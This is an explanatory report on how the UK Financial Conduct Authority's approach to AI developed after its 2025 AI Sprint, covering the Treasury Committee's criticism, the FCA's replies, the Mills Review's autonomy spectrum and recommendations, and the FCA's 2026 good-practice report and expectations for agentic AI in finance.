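The FCA had promised to influence the work of bodies such as the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN). It had worked with all three before the Sprint, as it said in the AI Update. On its web page about AI, the FCA lists research by each body that it was involved in, but all of it dates from November 2024 to March 2025, before the FCA made the promise.

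The Financial Stability Board published a report on monitoring AI in finance in October 2025. According to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2025), the board suggested that financial regulators within a country should share more data with each other about how firms use AI. It is unclear how far the FCA influenced the report.

A more definite result was the FCA's AI partnership with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which it announced on 12 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA partners with Singapore to drive growth and AI innovation* (2025). The FCA said the two would jointly test AI products and hold events, and share what they learn about regulation. It would also post an attaché to the British High Commission in Singapore. That post did not result from the Sprint, since Rathi's letter to the Prime Minister had already promised a presence in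 Asia.

The FCA and the Bank of England set up an AI Consortium to gather views from industry and other experts. The FCA also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, alongside the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. In the forum's 2025 work plan, members committed to studying how their rules apply to AI, including agentic AI, and to resolving any conflicts between those rules. This work fits the Sprint's call for coordination, but the forum was already working on AI in 2024.

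### No new rules for AI

The FCA kept the AI Spotlight open and in November invited firms to apply for joint Spotlight events with Singapore. It had also said it would add themes based on the uses discussed at the Sprint, which would be a small but direct result of the event.

Rathi's January letter to the Prime Minister shows that the FCA had decided against AI-specific rules before the Sprint, and the Sprint did not change that position. The FCA's Board held an extraordinary meeting on 14 January to review the draft letter (FCA, 2025).

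*New FCA webpage* (Lovegrove, 2025) reports that the FCA published a web page called "AI and the FCA: our approach" on 9 September 2025, the same day as its feedback on live testing. The FCA wrote there, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI," and said existing frameworks "mitigate many of the risks". It referred firms to its AI Update for details of how those frameworks apply. It had published the AI Update nine months before the Sprint, where participants asked for more clarity.

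## How the findings fared in 2026

Four days after the Sprint ended, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose MPs examine the work of the Treasury and the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in financial services. According to *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, the MPs asked whether the regulators should be doing more about the effects of AI on consumers and financial stability. The FCA had asked its Sprint participants a similar question, but about its own work.

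### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026, after receiving 84 written submissions. The MPs described the approach of the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury as "wait-and-see". According to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, they wrote that the public and the financial system faced "potential serious harm" because the regulators were not doing enough. Slaughter and May had described the FCA's approach in similar but more polite terms in 2024.

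One of the Committee's reasons was that firms did not know how the rules applied to AI. It said banks had "little practical clarity" on this, according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*. Jessica Rusu of the FCA had told the MPs about the high demand for its testing services, but this did not change their view. A testing service mostly helps the firms it admits, and most applicants for the first Supercharged Sandbox cohort were rejected, so they still had to work out the general rules for themselves.

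The MPs were also worried about suppliers, because the Treasury had not yet designated any major AI or cloud provider as a critical third party. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, later said that an outage at a major provider could be "extremely damaging" and that the Treasury's powers to designate providers were "sitting unused".

The Committee made three main requests:

- By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers are accountable for.
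- The regulators should run stress tests for AI, to find out how firms and markets would cope with a shock that AI caused or made worse.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

HFW points out that the Committee cannot impose legal obligations, so the regulators were free to refuse. The request for guidance resembles what Sprint participants asked for a year earlier under the theme of regulatory clarity. The Sprint also discussed critical third parties, but the FCA's summary includes nothing like the demand for stress tests.

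### The FCA's reply

The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The FCA described its work with industry over the previous year and said that its 2024 AI Update underpinned its innovation services (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It also said that the Mills Review, then in progress, would add to its evidence.

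The FCA defended having "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" by saying that AI was "unique in the foundational change it is driving at pace". This fits a little awkwardly with the AI Update, which argued that many AI risks are not unique to AI. Both claims could be true, since a fast-changing technology can cause familiar harms. But rapid change is a better argument against detailed rules, which take a long time to amend, than against guidance, which the FCA can revise on a web page.

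The FCA rejected the Committee's criticism but agreed to share examples of best practice, a version of the Committee's main request.

The other replies were less definite. The Treasury said it was gathering evidence on potential critical third parties and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. Hillier said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia". The Bank said it was working with authorities abroad on simulations of AI trading agents, to see when they might "herd", or all buy or sell at once. Finding the conditions that produce a shock would help with designing a stress test, but these simulations don't test whether particular firms could survive the shock, as a stress test usually does.

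### The Mills Review and the Sprint's main conclusion

The FCA published the Mills Review on 6 July. The FCA's Board had asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills, who called himself "an almost former regulator", had helped build the Consumer Duty, so he knew the rules well but was not a neutral judge of them.

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings with financial firms, technology companies, academics, consumer groups and regulators. Mills found that respondents wanted clarity on how to interpret the regulatory system and govern AI within it, not changes to the system itself. No firm argued for a different model of senior manager accountability, though many were considering how they would keep complying as they automated more of their work.

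Sprint participants had stressed the same need for clarity 17 months earlier. The agreement makes the finding more credible, because Mills collected much of his evidence in writing and from a wider range of sources. However, the two exercises were not fully independent, since the FCA commissioned both and some of the same organisations may well have contributed to each. The repetition is also slightly embarrassing for the FCA, because if firms were still asking in 2026 how the rules applied, its work in 2025 had not made that clear.

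In Phase 2 of the Sprint, the FCA had asked whether regulation needed to evolve. Mills answered that the overall framework was sound, but under the heading "The framework will need to evolve". He was mostly content with the rules for individual firms, while the bigger changes he wanted concerned what happens between firms and outside the FCA's remit.

### Five roles for the human

Mills organised the review around an "autonomy spectrum", which describes how a person's role changes as AI takes on more of the work. The savings examples in this table are invented.

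| Role of the human | What the AI does | Example with savings |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Calculates the interest on an account the customer has found |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Works through a savings plan with the customer |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Suggests an account, which the customer may reject |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the human to authorise | Sets up a transfer and waits for the customer to confirm it |
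| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Moves money whenever it finds a better rate, up to a set amount |

("Consultant" is a confusing name, as the AI seems to be doing the consulting.)

The Sprint teams had listed agents among the uses they expected by 2030 and had discussed accountability for each use of AI. The spectrum helps show how agents affect accountability. A customer who has to confirm a transfer set up by AI has a chance to notice a mistake, but an observer may have agreed to the limits months earlier and know nothing about the transfer until the money has gone. According to Mills, the questions therefore shift from accuracy to the harder issues of consent, accountability and redress. He thought few parts of financial services would become entirely autonomous.

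He was surprised by the pace of change. More than 20 frontier models had come out since he started work in late 2025, and firms were already piloting agents. The Sprint's participants were right to put agents on their list, but 2030 now looks late for agents to first appear.

### Trust and AI advisers

Participants at the Sprint had agreed that the sector would not get the full benefits of AI without trust. The consumer research for the Mills Review allows a rough check of this view against public opinion. One in five UK adults said they were open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest where choices felt complex or the stakes were high, particularly in debt advice, pensions and investments. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice.

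The first figure broadly supports the Sprint's findings. One in five adults is roughly 11 million people, plenty of potential customers for the AI financial advisers that the teams expected. The large majority are not yet open to the idea, so trust probably does limit adoption. Mills concluded that trust, control and access all had to be right before consumers would adopt AI finance agents.

Participants talked about trust largely as something the sector needed to build, which is harder to reconcile with the 26% who already trust tools that financial firms do not run. Mills found limited awareness that formal routes to recourse would not apply. Someone who gets bad pension advice from a general chatbot usually can't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, as they could if the advice came from a regulated adviser.

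Sprint participants discussed preconceived mistrust of AI and suggested comparing AI with a human process to see whether the mistrust was fair. The research suggests that people may also trust a tool without knowing what protection they have given up, and more trust would not help them.

Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so for most people the realistic alternative to an AI adviser is no adviser. An AI that is somewhat worse than a good human adviser might still leave them better off. But it could also leave them much worse off if it persuaded them to make a large pension transfer they would never have considered alone.

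These figures are self-reported, and some people who say in a survey that they are open to AI decisions may hesitate when asked to hand over their savings. The two questions also measure different things, since a person can trust ChatGPT to explain a mortgage without wanting it to choose one.

### Risks that no single firm can see

The Sprint teams had touched on market concentration and reliance on outside suppliers. Mills went much further, calling system-level risk the most significant change for the FCA to monitor. If many firms rely on similar models, data or infrastructure, they may all make the same mistake at once. A fault in one widely used model could spread quickly through firms and markets.

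Harm could also come from agents that work properly. Mills put the amount in low-interest accounts at £300bn. If agents moved a tenth of it to accounts paying two percentage points more, savers would gain £600m a year, an outcome the Consumer Duty is meant to encourage. But the banks that lost the deposits would have to replace £30bn of funding, perhaps within days if the agents all reacted to the same change in rates. Those banks might respond by cutting their best rates or attaching new conditions. Mills thought continuous movement of money could, in theory, change pricing and products in this way. An FCA supervisor who checked each bank and each agent separately might find nothing wrong.

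The other addition concerns the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need the FCA's authorisation and those that don't. The FCA regulates by activity, so a general-purpose chatbot could influence what millions of people do with their money without clear oversight. The perimeter also matters for competition. The Sprint's teams had been unsure whether AI would help new lenders or concentrate the market, and Mills also saw both possibilities. He added that whoever controls a customer's AI agent may decide which products the customer sees, and the controller could be a technology company outside the perimeter.

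The review gave more attention than the Sprint's published summary to the risks of personalisation, including opaque pricing and personalised manipulation.

Mills made seven priority recommendations to the FCA:

1. Secure the regulatory perimeter and adapt it.
2. Strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole system.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules, including how senior managers' accountability works in practice.
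4. Expand the AI Lab.
5. Put in place the foundations for agentic finance.
6. Build an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI tools help human supervisors find patterns and emerging harms across firms.
7. Develop a trustworthy AI service, run in the public interest, to improve people's financial capability.

The fourth builds directly on the programme that included the Sprint. The first, second and sixth go well beyond the Sprint's four themes, and the FCA cannot carry out all of them alone because Parliament sets the regulatory perimeter. Mills left the decisions to the FCA's Board and executives.

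### The good-practice report of October

On 19 October the FCA published the examples it had promised. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) describes good practice and areas for improvement, using evidence from industry, supervision and the AI Lab. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists the three areas the FCA covers: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

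Operational resilience means a firm's ability to keep important services running when something fails. If a bank uses one provider's model to answer customers, check payments for fraud and sort complaints, a single outage could disrupt all three. The FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*). The guidance for firms therefore covers part of the Committee's concern about suppliers. The FCA can use guidance to tell a bank to have a fallback, but guidance does not put the supplier under regulators' oversight, as designation would.

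Latham & Watkins expected closer supervision and advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices, be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations, and keep their approach under review. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports a stronger warning from lawyers, who expected supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies. Lawyers stand to gain from such warnings, and the number means little without details of how serious the failings were. But the examples do seem likely to affect senior managers, because a manager who ignores a published example of poor practice will find it harder to argue that the meaning of "reasonable steps" was unclear.

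The report also included some of what the FCA had learned from AI Live Testing, which firms outside the trials could use before the full evaluation comes out. These lessons do not replace the evaluation, because the FCA can choose an instructive example from a trial without showing how many trials succeeded or whether customers did better than they would have without the AI.

On the same day, the FCA published Rusu's speech to a Bloomberg event (Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*). Latham & Watkins was apparently drawing on this speech when it reported that the FCA was incorporating the Mills recommendations into its current work and becoming an "agentic regulator" itself. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reports that the FCA also called on AI providers to do more to protect consumers. Such an appeal is a weak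 tool, but the FCA has few other tools for chatbots that stay outside its regulatory perimeter.

### The expectations for agents

The FCA addressed that boundary on 24 November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes what each group should do.

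Technology providers should check whether what their agents do requires authorisation. Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation if its agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice. An agent that doesn't need authorisation at launch may need it later, for instance if a shopping assistant that lists credit cards starts applying for them. The FCA said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and to back them with operational safeguards.

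Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the firms' AI, whether it was built in-house or bought. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. This is more specific than the AI Update and addresses some of the concerns about bought-in models that respondents raised during 2025. However, a supplier may still refuse to disclose what the firm needs to know.

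The newest part is about agents that belong to the customer. Suppose that someone tells an agent to keep £500 in a current account and put the rest in the best savings account it can find. The agent then instructs the bank to send £4,000 to a company the customer has never dealt with. Under the FCA's expectations, the bank should have worked out beforehand:

- how it can tell that an agent is giving the instruction
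- what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do
- whether to accept payments that an agent instructs at all
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong

The FCA also asked firms to weigh the liabilities they might take on by accepting such instructions. Those include the loss if the company turned out to be fraudulent, but the FCA's request doesn't settle who would bear it. A cautious bank might refuse all payments from agents, which would protect the bank but stop customers from using an agent to pay.

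Six days later, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had outlined good and poor practice for agents and said that agents needed clear limits to protect consumers. This fits the Mills research, which found that people want control before they delegate.

### Whether this met the Committee's request

The FCA met the deadline, and its October report came out about ten weeks early. The FCA covered both subjects the Committee had named and added resilience and agents.

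The guidance is less clearly "comprehensive". Examples can make a general duty easier to understand, and ICMA, the bond market trade body, had asked for them in January 2025. But the FCA based its examples largely on what it has seen at firms, so they will be most useful for existing uses of AI, while firms had the most trouble with what Latham & Watkins called "new and untested scenarios". Examples are also less help in deciding whether, say, 90% accuracy is enough, because the answer depends on what the system does and who suffers from its errors. On balance, the FCA gave the Committee most of the guidance it had asked for, but in a looser form and nearly 21 months after Sprint participants had asked for clarity.

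The FCA said it would post regular updates on its agentic AI page and hold an Agentic Policy Sprint. Albu reports that the sprint will be for firms, policymakers and technology providers, a list that does not include consumer representatives, who took part in the January 2025 sprint.
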